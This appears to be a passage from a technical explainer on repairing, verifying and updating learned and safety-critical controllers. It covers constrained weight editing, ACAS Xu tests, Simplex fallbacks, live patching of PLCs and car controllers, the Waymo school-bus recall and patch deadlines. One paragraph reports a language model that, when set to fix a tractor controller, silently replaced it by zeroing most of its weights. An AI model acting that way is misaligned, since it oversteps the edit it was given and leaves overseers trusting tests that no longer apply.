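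The valve opens by 3 percentage points per degree up to 184 °C, where the graph has a fold, and by 1 point per degree above that. It is 54% open at 186 °C and 58% open at 190 °C. Engineers want at least 60% throughout this range. If they add a to the weight 3 and b to the weight −2, the opening becomes

v = 40 + (3 + a) · max(0, d) + (−2 + b) · max(0, d − 4)

Between 186 °C and 190 °C the graph is a single straight line for any a and b. A straight line stays above 60 if both of its ends do, so a requirement about infinitely many temperatures reduces to two conditions:

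54 + 6a + 2b ≥ 60 (at 186 °C)

58 + 10a + 6b ≥ 60 (at 190 °C)

The total change, |a| + |b|, is smallest when a = 1 and b = 0. A problem that minimises a linear quantity under linear conditions is called a linear program. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of unknowns.

For a network with more inputs and outputs, the problem is to find the list of weight changes Δ that

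minimises Σ|Δ|, subject to A · (N(x) + J(x) · Δ) ≤ c at every corner x

Here N(x) is the output before the repair, J(x) is a table of how much each output moves per unit change in each weight, and A and c describe the allowed outputs. The folds divide the stated region into flat-sided pieces, and "the corners" means the corners of every piece.

The problem stays linear only if the folds do not move. In the example, a weight in an earlier layer fixes the fold at 184 °C, and editing that weight would move it. Repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the edited copy calculates the values. The folds therefore stay where they were, and the output changes linearly with the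 weights of any one layer in the edited copy. Running both copies can nearly double the arithmetic, and a controller as close to its deadline as the pendulum's network would not have time for that. Editing only the last layer does not require a second copy.

The repair also makes the reactor's valve open 48% instead of 46% at 182 °C, where nothing was wrong. The smallest change to the weights is not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour. Engineers could require that nothing change below 184 °C, which forces a = 0 and b = 3, but the valve would then be 76% open at 190 °C. If they also capped it at 70% there, b would have to be at least 3 and at most 2. The linear program would then prove that no edit to these two weights can meet all the conditions, which failed attempts at fine-tuning can't prove.

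This kind of repair also tends to meet a limit exactly, with no margin. At 186 °C, the repaired valve opens to exactly the required 60%. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools treat the weights as continuous and round them afterwards. If storage rounded a from 1 to 0.99, the valve would open only 59.94% and the proof would no longer apply. Engineers can leave a small margin in the conditions, and they should check the rounded weights because the controller will run with those.

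### Collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have tested repairs on the ACAS Xu networks for years because the networks are small and their safety requirements are precise. The one that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired has 13,350 parameters. It takes five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and chooses one of five turning advisories. Earlier work had shown that it violated a safety property. They edited its last layer to repair it on ten flat slices through the five-dimensional region where the violations lay. They used the linear program to prove that editing any other single layer could not repair it on those slices.

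The repaired network was then tested on two sets of 5,466 inputs from outside the repair set. The old network had given wrong advice on every input in one set and right advice on every input in the other.

| Result | Constrained editing | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before, right after | 5,176 | 5,250 |
| Right before, wrong after | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21.2 seconds | Stopped unfinished after 78 minutes |

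Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the old errors, but it introduced 650 new ones. Even on the examples used for the repair, the number of wrong answers rose from 3 to 181. A version that adjusted one layer at a time lost less than 1% of the right answers, but it also left more errors in the repair set than the original network had.

The edited network still gave wrong advice on 290 inputs because its guarantee covered only the ten slices. The available software could calculate the folds only in two dimensions for networks of this size. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes a later method that removed this restriction and repaired regions of an image network with 784 inputs.

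Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced the two-copy method and defined the problem of provable repair, but others were already attempting repairs with guarantees. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) reports success in 98.46% of its ACAS Xu tasks, taking an average of 6.5 minutes per network. Across all its repaired networks, including image classifiers, fidelity to the originals was 97.51%.

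### A better average can hide new failures

Fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy from 50% to 92% across the two test sets, which contain 10,932 inputs in total. But the network now gave wrong advice in nearly one in eight of the cases it used to get right. A manager who saw only the average accuracies would probably approve the update.

The average also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Half of these inputs were chosen because the old network failed on them, but such cases should be rare in service. If they made up 1% of the test, the same fine-tuning would have lowered accuracy from 99% to about 88%. It is safer to run the old and new networks on identical inputs and examine every case that only the new one gets wrong.

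Sotoudeh and Thakur found similar losses on images. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 8 to 15 percentage points, and constrained editing lowered it by 1 to 5. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3 to 56 points, depending on its settings and the number of examples. These figures are good evidence that regressions are common after fine-tuning, but they can't be used to predict the rate for a chemical plant. Even the ACAS Xu test counted separate pieces of advice, not whole flights. Published regression rates for complete control tasks are scarce.

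### Small changes in a feedback loop

A misread photograph does not affect the next photograph. A controller's command changes the process, and therefore the controller's next input. Often this helps, because the next measurement lets the controller correct a single odd command. A small, consistent change is more dangerous. Suppose the reactor's deviation d from 180 °C would grow by 10% a minute without correction, and the controller removes a fraction k of it each minute:

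next d = (1.10 − k) · d

The deviation shrinks by 2% a minute if k is 0.12, but grows by 2% a minute if an update lowers k to 0.08. With the reactor starting at 182 °C, the two controllers' first corrections differ by only 0.08 °C. After an hour, the old controller has brought the reactor down to 180.6 °C, while the updated one has let it reach 186.6 °C. A test at the starting temperature that accepted any command within 0.1 °C of the old one would have passed the update.

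The command that needs repair may also come long before the visible failure. A car may hit an obstacle despite braking as hard as it can, because it was going too fast several seconds earlier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore search backwards. Their software starts from a group of states where the controller is about to fail and looks for any command that keeps the process safe for one more step. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for commands that keep it safe for two steps, then three, until it finds commands that work or reaches the start.

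The software then changes only the commands involved. The repair may lead the process into states it never reached before, where the old commands may be wrong, so the software recalculates the process's possible paths from the earliest step that the repair affects. It repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including docking and car driving. The search always ends, though sometimes with the answer "unknown". The method requires a controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells, with one command for each, so a plant with an ordinary neural network would first have to replace it.

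Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start from a controller that already has a safety proof. The proof is a function B of the state x, zero or negative wherever the process may start and positive in every unsafe state, with

B(next x) ≤ λ · B(x), where λ is between 0 and 1

If B is not positive now, it can't be positive at the next step, so the process never becomes unsafe. When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and keeps the old controller and proof outside the box. Inside the box, it first looks for a new proof for the old controller. If that fails, it adjusts the controller, and it retrains the controller only if adjusting fails too. Finally, it checks each way of entering and leaving the box, because the two proofs have to agree at the border.

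The method succeeded on all four benchmarks with five new obstacles and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long. The local repair lowered the controllers' reward by 16.2% on average. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since going around an obstacle usually lowers the reward.

Language models can edit weights too. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, gave two of them an unstable network for steering a tractor and let each test 25 versions in simulation. Both produced a working controller, but one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, set 227 of the network's 253 weights to zero and changed all the others. This put a new controller in the old file, and test results for the old network would not apply to it. Comparing the two sets of weights before installation would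 reveal a replacement like this.

### Rechecking the controller

The quickest check is to replay recorded incidents and see whether the repaired controller now gives the right command. But the recording shows how the process responded to the old command, so once the new controller does something different, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Replay can confirm that the valve opens 60% at 186 °C, but not that the reactor then cools.

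A simulator can be used to recheck a repaired controller because it calculates a response to each new command. It can also run thousands of upsets that the plant has never had. But rechecking a controller in the same simulator it was trained in will miss anything the simulator gets wrong. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, strayed much further from its path in reality than in simulation.

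In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the repaired software runs on the real control computer, with its real connections, while another computer simulates the process. This catches late commands and errors from rounded weights, which a simulation on a developer's workstation may miss. The results still depend on how accurately the process is simulated.

Formal verification covers every input in a stated region, including those nobody thought to test. For small networks, it is now fast enough to repeat after each repair. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) set 186 checks on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, so a complete round takes at most six hours. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. However, these networks have only 300 neurons each, and the checks cover single pieces of advice,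 not a whole flight.

Reusing earlier proofs saves more time. Kresse and colleagues restart verification at the first affected step, and Lv and colleagues keep the earlier proof for the region outside the box. In a Simplex system, the set of states from which the fallback can recover also stays valid. After full retraining, any proof about the network itself must be redone.

Zheng and colleagues argue that strong results for a single model do not show that the whole system behaves correctly, and that tests and proofs should inform each other. A failure in simulation can reveal a wrong assumption in a proof, and the limits of a proof show where more testing is needed. For the reactor, engineers might prove that the valve command is correct for every temperature up to 190 °C and test what happens when the coolant is unusually warm.

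### How much can testing prove?

Suppose the repaired controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in n hours is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, solve

e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a controller runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. A bound of one in a million per hour therefore requires about three million failure-free hours, or 375 years for a reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

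A fleet collects hours much faster. If 4,000 robotaxis each drove 12 hours a day, they would reach three million hours in about two months, but the public would be part of the test. The hours also wouldn't be independent, since a fault that appears only in snow could produce no failures all summer and dozens on the first snowy day. Any update to the weights restarts the count, because the clean record belongs to the previous version. If the company updated this fleet every month, no version would reach three million hours.

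Simulation can provide the test hours, but the bound then applies only to the simulated process. Testing the situation that caused the trouble is often more useful. If the repaired reactor controller handles 1,000 varied upsets near 186 °C without a failure, the bound is 0.3% per upset. At ten such upsets a year, that is at most about one failure in 33 years, provided the test upsets resemble the real ones.

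### Waymo and the school buses

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the update some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction, and the older feature moved the car. Testing the new predictions or the older feature alone could easily have missed this fault.

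The first known case of a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. After validation, it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The fix stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. The same release contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell what each change achieved.

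Waymo filed the recall later, on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

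The district had asked Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. That would have prevented violations in those hours whether or not the model was fixed, but it would also have removed about eight hours of service a day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined and said it believed its fixes were sufficient. Its safety chief told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

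The district counted at least five more violations after Waymo had told it that the problem was fixed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but an incident on 12 January 2026 happened eight weeks after the last car received it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the American transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

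The software fix may have worked as intended that morning, since the car stopped and waited. The human check failed, so replaying the autumn's incidents against the new software would not have revealed the problem. A recheck of the whole system would have had to include the remote staff and the video they see.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the regulator's file, points out that a query is not a finding that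 the fix failed and that the total number of incidents is confidential.

"Most" is hard to interpret without that total. About nine weeks passed between the faulty release reaching most of the fleet and the end of the repair. If NHTSA's count ran until October 2026, it would include about 50 weeks after the repair. Roughly 85% of incidents would fall after the fix if the weekly rate hadn't changed, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen. If the count ended in January, the same majority would suggest that the fix had made little difference. The fleet also grew during this time, which would add incidents even if the rate per car hadn't risen.

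Waymo's claim about citations is also hard to assess, because only miles driven near a stopped school bus test the fix, and there are very few of those in the summer holidays. A citation also requires somebody to record and report the violation. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at two million miles a week in October 2025. By the rule of three, three weeks without a violation would give an upper bound of one violation per two million miles, but that counts all miles driven. Counts of how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the fix would allow a comparison, and Waymo presumably has the data to estimate them.

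## Can the controller be replaced while the process keeps running?

An availability target of 99.9% allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year for a system that has to run continuously. With monthly patches and no other outages, that is about 44 minutes per patch. For the hypothetical reactor, which has to run 8,000 hours a year, the same target allows 40 minutes per patch. A patch that stopped the plant and required a 24-hour start-up would use up three years of the reactor's allowed downtime.

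The reactor can run on its PID loop while staff patch the learned controller, which loses less output than shutting down. Running for 40 minutes with a tenth less feed loses as much output as a four-minute stop. This doesn't help a car whose only fallback is to pull over, or the reactor when the PID loop needs the patch. Both cases need an online update, which changes the control software while the process keeps running.

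### The upgrade paradox

Critical systems often run the same software on three computers and use whichever command at least two of them agree on. This protects against a broken computer, but Sha and colleagues pointed out that it makes upgrades difficult, a problem they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it whenever the new software behaves differently, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, the new software wins every vote, even when a bug makes its command wrong.

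The paradox arises because the vote compares commands. If the old software opens the reactor's coolant valve 60% and the new software opens it 65%, the vote registers a fault, even if both settings cool the reactor well. Sha and colleagues proposed checking the effect on the process instead. They call two controllers analytically redundant if both meet the stated requirements, even when their commands differ. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are analytically redundant in this sense, because either keeps a passenger alive.

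In their design, one computer controls the process while the others check that it stays within limits. If a majority of the checking computers detect a violation, another computer takes over. The changeover happens within two sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable, based on the longest sampling period of any of the computers. For computers that sample every 4 ms, that is 8 ms. If the reactor's computers sampled every half minute, the changeover could take a full minute, long enough for a temperature rising at 2 °C a minute to go from the monitor's threshold of 188 °C to the PID loop's limit of 190 °C.

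The Simplex architecture applies this idea to upgrades, so a new controller can take control without winning a vote. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In a three-computer version, even an attacker with full administrator rights on one computer could not degrade the control. The demonstration covered mistakes that the designers had not chosen, though it was not a systematic test.

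In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated the method for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard chip-making step in which an electrically excited gas deposits a thin film on a wafer. This brought the idea closer to industrial use, though a demonstration is a much smaller test than years of production.

### From the signature to shadow running

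An online update begins with a check of the file's digital signature, which shows who issued the file but not whether it is free of faults. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, came from CrowdStrike itself. Mugarza Inchausti (2019), in *Quarantine-mode based Live Patching for Zero Downtime Safety-critical Systems*, also requires one person to start the update and a separate auditor to approve it, and the system logs both. The delivery route needs protection too, and according to *Kintsugi* (2025), earlier methods for patching running devices neglected this.

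The new version then goes into memory beside the old one, so the software can switch to it between two control cycles. If an update instead overwrote a neural network's weights one by one while the network was running, the reactor would briefly take commands from an untested mixture of the old and new networks, a problem that ordinary patches rarely have.

Running two versions at once takes more memory and processor time than running one. The pendulum network had only 0.024 ms to spare in each cycle, so it could not share its processor with a second network. Sha and colleagues suggest either limiting the processor time of new software or giving the trusted controller higher priority, so that a runaway new version can't use up the time it needs. Even if the new version loads successfully when demand is low, a slowdown may still occur when both versions are busy.

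A running program also has a state, such as the accumulated error in a PID loop. Mugarza, Parra and Jacob (2018), in *Analysis of Existing Dynamic Software Updating Techniques*, explain that an update has to convert this state into a form the new code understands. If the old software stores a valve opening as 70 and the new software expects 0.70, copying the value unchanged would make the valve appear to be open a hundred times too far. Timing matters too, because in a program with several simultaneous tasks, one task may stop for the update while holding a resource that another task needs before it can stop, and the whole program then hangs.

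Some learned controllers, like the pendulum's network, have no state to transfer because they calculate each command from the current readings alone. Other networks carry numbers forward from one cycle to the next as memory. A retrained network generally can't use the old network's numbers, so it has to build up its own memory from live sensor readings. If it needs the last half hour of temperatures, its commands are unreliable for the first half hour.

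During that time the new version can run in shadow, where it receives the real inputs and calculates commands that are not used. The patent *Method for evaluating, an automation system and a controller* describes this arrangement for industrial controllers. Two versions of a program receive the same inputs, only one version's results reach the process, and the controller reports the differences. Shadow running is good at finding crashes, late commands and wildly wrong outputs. Sha and colleagues note that two reasonable controllers tend to agree most when the process is far from its setpoint, because both push hard in the same direction, so a disagreement there deserves attention.

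Shadow running can't show how the process would respond to the new controller. The earlier faulty update, for example, removes 8% of the reactor's temperature deviation each minute instead of 12%, which lets the deviation grow. If the update runs in shadow from 182 °C, its proposed correction differs from the old controller's by 0.08 °C at first. The old controller still runs the reactor, so the deviation shrinks, and after an hour the two corrections differ by only about 0.02 °C. The new controller would have let the reactor reach 186.6 °C in that hour.

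### Handing over authority

The next step is to let the new controller act within narrow limits, though a good result at one limit doesn't show that a wider one is safe. Suppose the new controller's correction may differ from the old one's by at most 0.1 °C a minute. The faulty update again lets the temperature drift up from 182 °C, but the limit takes effect at 182.5 °C, and the reactor slowly settles at 185 °C instead of running away. An alert operator would notice the drift and stop the update, but a less alert one might accept a steady 185 °C as a quirk of the new version and widen the limit to 0.2 °C a minute. The reactor would then head for 190 °C, and the monitor would have to intervene at 188 °C.

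Mugarza Inchausti's framework, Cetratus, has a comparable stage called quarantine mode. The new version runs under monitoring in a separate partition of the computer, which keeps its faults from spreading, until it has proved trustworthy enough. He tried the framework on two updates. One encrypted the data that a building's energy manager sent to an outside service, and the other replaced a weak method of authenticating radio messages to trains. Both changed how a system protects its messages, so they are better evidence for ordinary security patches than for new weights.

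Operators must judge how quickly to widen the limits. The six-month trial at Yokkaichi and the gradual handover in the Chinese data centre involved first installations, with no known flaw waiting for a fix. A plant that took six months over each security patch would be exposed to known flaws for most of the year. Slow widening also can't reveal a fault that appears only with winter coolant if the whole trial takes place in summer.

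### Rolling back

The old version should stay loaded and ready throughout. In the original Simplex procedure, the software could delete the old version once the switch had succeeded, which saves memory but leaves no quick way to revert if a fault appears a week later.

Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo changes in the physical process. If staff notice the faulty update after an hour, the old controller takes over a reactor at 186.6 °C instead of 182 °C. The old controller also needs a state it can use, so any state conversion made during the update has to work in reverse. If the update fixed a security flaw, rolling back brings the flaw back.

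Rollback is harder when several controllers work together. *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* (Feiler and Li, 1998) describes two inverted pendulums that carried a rod between them, each with its own controller, while a coordinator kept them aligned. When one pendulum switched to its safety controller, it ignored the coordinator's position commands while the other kept obeying them, so the two would drift out of line. A similar mismatch could also happen in a plant, where a unit upstream of the reactor might keep sending full feed after the reactor had fallen back to a PID loop that could handle only 90% of it. Feiler and Li propose working out beforehand which versions are compatible. When one part falls back, the others then move to a matching version, for instance by making the healthy pendulum follow the recovering one. The parts don't have to switch at the same instant, because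 a physical process responds slowly enough to tolerate a brief mismatch.

### Two seconds without control

Yokogawa built online upgrades into one of its earlier industrial control systems, CENTUM CS. Ito, Nishida and colleagues, in *Online System Upgrade on CENTUM CS FCSs*, describe a control station with two processors, one in control and one on standby. The upgrade goes as follows:

1. The software checks that both processors are running, that the standby has enough memory and that the installed versions support online upgrades.
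2. It stops the standby processor and loads the new system software there.
3. It copies the current control data to the standby and keeps the copy up to date while the old side controls the process.
4. The old side stops and the new side takes over. For about two seconds, the outputs stay at their last values.
5. The old side receives the new software and becomes the standby.

The user confirms each step and can return to the previous version during the upgrade or afterwards. The new side skips its normal start-up routine, which would withhold its outputs for a while or force the controls into manual mode.

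Freezing the outputs for two seconds hardly affects the reactor. If it is warming by 2 °C a minute, it gains about 0.07 °C in that time. The pendulum's controller would miss 500 control periods, and the pole would fall. A car at 110 km/h would travel 61 metres with its steering fixed.

The process has no standby from step 2 until the end of step 5, so a hardware failure during the upgrade could leave it without a controller. Afterwards both processors run the same new software, so a bug could stop both. Delaying step 5 for a few days would keep the old version available, but the plant would have no matching standby during that time.

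Other redundant pairs are updated in a different order. In a procedure from CODESYS, which makes software for PLCs, an engineer downloads the new program to the active controller first. Its old program stops before the new one loads, so the process depends on the partner from the start. Yokogawa's order seems safer, because the old side stays in control until the new software has loaded successfully.

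### Patching a controller while it runs

Most plant equipment has no second processor. Ordinary patching requires a reboot to load the new code, which *ICSPatch* (2022) describes as unsuitable for devices that control critical processes. Live patching, also called hotpatching, changes a running program without a restart.

*Save the Bruised Striver* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) patches three widely used PLC models from Rockwell Automation while the process keeps running. A PLC repeats a scan cycle in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The method places a breakpoint at the faulty code, where the processor jumps to the patch, runs it and then continues after the faulty part. The change takes effect at the end of a scan cycle, so no cycle mixes old and new code.

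They fixed 20 real flaws this way. The scan cycle, which took 0.14 to 0.30 ms before patching, became 0.3% to 0.7% longer with hardware breakpoints and 2.7% to 4.7% longer with software breakpoints. In the least steady controller, the largest deviation in cycle time rose from 0.45 to 0.53 ms. These times are all far below the 10 ms at which the controllers shut themselves down for being late.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked an unpatched controller on a gas pipeline test bed. Three attacks crashed it and cut gas delivery by about a third over a total of 15 minutes. They then patched the controller with the gas flowing and repeated the attacks, which no longer affected delivery. However, the researchers spent about four months working out how the first model operated. The owner also has to install the patching software while the controller is offline, and reverse-engineering the device voids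 the warranty. The patches arrive through a debugging port, which attackers could also use.

Cars have tighter deadlines. In many car controllers, the processor runs its program directly from flash memory and can't read that memory during a write or erase. In *Patchlings*, Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) measured the delay on an automotive test board. Erasing a block of flash took 5.9 ms, nearly twelve times the 0.5 ms deadline of a simulated electronic brake. Their method adds each patch to reserved empty space, so it never erases flash in normal operation. Adding a patch blocks the memory for only about 0.07 ms, and the brake task met every deadline while they patched another task.

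Liu and colleagues allow for a patch's running time by reserving a few microseconds in every task from the start. The task waits out any reserved time that a patch doesn't use, so other tasks are unaffected as long as the patch fits. A patch may not always fit, since one fix made a small piece of code take almost four times as long. The method cannot yet fully remove a patch. An empty patch can replace a bad one, but it doesn't restore any data that the bad patch changed. The method was tested on a board, not in a car.

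*Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) reports fixes for 102 published flaws in small real-time operating systems, with trials on medical devices and software-based PLCs. The extra running time was at most 260 clock cycles, or about 0.003 ms on an 80 MHz processor.

| Method | What it changes | Measured delay | Needed beforehand |
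| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ito and colleagues | System software of a control station | Outputs frozen for about 2 s | Second processor, suitable start-up program |
| Zhou and colleagues | PLC firmware | 0.001 to 0.007 ms per patched flaw in each cycle | Patching software, installed offline |
| Liu and colleagues | Program of a car controller | About 0.004 ms per patched call | Placeholders in the original program |

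None of these tests involved a learned controller. The live patches were small, from 16 bytes to about 5 kilobytes, and most probably just added a missing check. Even the pendulum's network has 769 weights, and retraining may change every one, so new weights need the full sequence from loading to gradual handover. Live patching is better suited to the software beneath the controller. Mugarza and colleagues report that Red Hat, SUSE and Oracle already sell it for the Linux kernel, though it replaces only individual functions. Updating PyTorch would still normally require restarting the network's software and relying on the fallback in the meantime.

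### Releasing an update across a fleet

A fleet's owner can send an update to a few machines first, but a small first group mainly catches frequent faults. Suppose a new release for 4,000 robotaxis has a fault that shows up once in every 1,000 car-days. If every car gets the release at once, there will be about four incidents a day. If 40 cars get it for a week, they cover 280 car-days, and the chance of seeing the fault is only 24%. With 400 cars, the chance is 94%, and there would be about three incidents that week instead of the 28 expected across the whole fleet.

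The length of each stage should depend on how soon a fault could appear. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost at once, so a first group of a few thousand machines would have exposed it within the hour. Jeep's update failed only later, during driving. Waymo's fault appeared only around school buses, so a first group that drove only at night would have missed it, whatever its size. Somebody also has to notice the incidents, and the first publicly known school-bus case came only after most of the fleet had the release.

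While a security patch is released in stages, cars that have not yet received it remain open to attack. Publishing the patch may increase their risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A staged release therefore makes more sense for new driving behaviour than for fixing a flaw that attackers are already using, unless the owner can cut off the exposed connection for the waiting cars.

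A single plant can sometimes stage an update too. A data centre with eleven cooling units could update two of them while the other nine compensate for any mistakes. The invented plant has only one reactor, so it has to rely entirely on widening the limits gradually.

### When the trusted part needs the update

Every step so far relies on the fallback controller and the safety monitor to catch a bad update. When one of them needs updating, nothing simpler is left to catch its faults. The reactor would still have its trip, although using it means a shutdown and a risky restart, but a moving car may have nothing comparable.

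Mugarza and colleagues describe the dilemma of patching a security flaw in a nuclear reactor's protection system. The operator can halt the reactor for the update, switch off the protection while the reactor runs, or leave the flaw in place. Even halting the reactor doesn't free every system for patching. The cooling has to keep working because the fuel still gives off heat, at about 6.5% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown. They conclude that such systems need to be updated while they run, but none of the updating techniques they surveyed complied with safety standards.

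In the design by Sha and colleagues, the trusted controller is a replaceable unit with more privileges than the others. Their procedure can replace it, but includes no special way to check whether the new controller deserves the same trust. The upgrade paradox also applies to the many plants that have three trip channels and stop the process when two of them agree. Technicians can update one channel at a time while the other two keep monitoring the process. After the first update, a bug that stops the updated channel from signaling a trip does no harm, because the two old channels can still stop the process. After the second update, the same bug could disable the trip.

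Changing the fallback controller and the monitor's threshold in the right order can remove some of the risk. If a retuned PID loop can recover the reactor only from temperatures up to 186 °C, as in the earlier example, staff should lower the threshold from 188 °C to, say, 184 °C before installing the new loop. If the new loop can recover the reactor from higher temperatures than the old one, they should install it before raising the threshold. In either case, they can choose a quiet hour, reduce the feed and have an operator ready at the valve.

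A new monitor can run beside the old one, with either able to switch to the fallback. This may double the number of needless switches, but it keeps the old protection while staff watch the new monitor. Staff also learn more from running a monitor in shadow than from running a controller that way, because a monitor normally doesn't affect the process. A month in shadow gives them a fair count of the monitor's false alarms but little evidence about missed failures, since real failures are rare. To check for misses, they would have to feed it recorded or simulated failures.

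Some parts can't be updated online without advance preparation. Ito and colleagues require a start-up program that already supports the procedure, and their upgrade doesn't replace that program. Zhou and colleagues have to install their patching software offline, and Liu and colleagues need placeholders in the original code. Fixing a flaw in one of these parts requires a shutdown, so the buyer's choice of controller largely determines which later patches will stop the plant.

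## Should a fix go in now, at the next shutdown or never?

Suppose a supplier publishes a security patch that can only be installed while a reactor is stopped, and the next planned shutdown is eight months away. The owner can stop the plant and install the patch now, leave the flaw open until the shutdown, or never install it. Stopping now adds a restart, which is itself risky, and leaves less time to test the patch. Waiting gives attackers eight months to use the flaw.

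### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

AI tools made flaws much easier to find in 2026. By mid-November, Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws that year, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) puts disclosed flaws 114% above their 2025 total and exploits 70% above theirs. If both percentages cover the same software, attackers were about a fifth less likely to exploit a given flaw than in 2025, though they exploited more flaws in total.

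CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reports many incidents in which attackers used programs that let a language model carry out stages of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA found that the programs let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but that the attacks relied on the same techniques and flaws as before.

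Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to much the same conclusion that month. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an NCSC post about automated attacks that hit organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some services went down, and some attackers gained a foothold for further attacks. The NCSC found that attackers were using familiar tools and exploiting familiar weaknesses, but could now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

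Neither agency put a number on the increase in speed, and CISA did not disclose how many incidents it had handled, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Older figures from Mandiant show that, among the exploited flaws it tracked, the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. A plant that patches once a year will nearly always be too late for flaws like these. Most flaws are never exploited, but an owner can't reliably tell in advance which ones will be.

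### Late patches and missing ones

Industrial owners have never patched nearly that fast. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable from the internet and found that fewer than 30% had moved to a corrected version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Other organisations aren't necessarily much better. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

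Some flaws have no fix to install. SynSaber, an industrial security company, reviewed 670 flaws from CISA's industrial advisories in the first half of 2023 and found that 34% had no patch or other remedy from the supplier. That count is three years old, and suppliers may have fixed some of those flaws since. Older operational systems may also be hard to patch or unable to support modern protections, according to Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

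The number of patches is also growing. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* advises organisations to prepare for a wave of patches addressing decades of neglected technical problems. A plant that could once handle patches individually will need a quick way to decide which ones can wait.

### Deadlines of three, 14 and 60 days

The American government adopted such a method on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive to federal civilian agencies, bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

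- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
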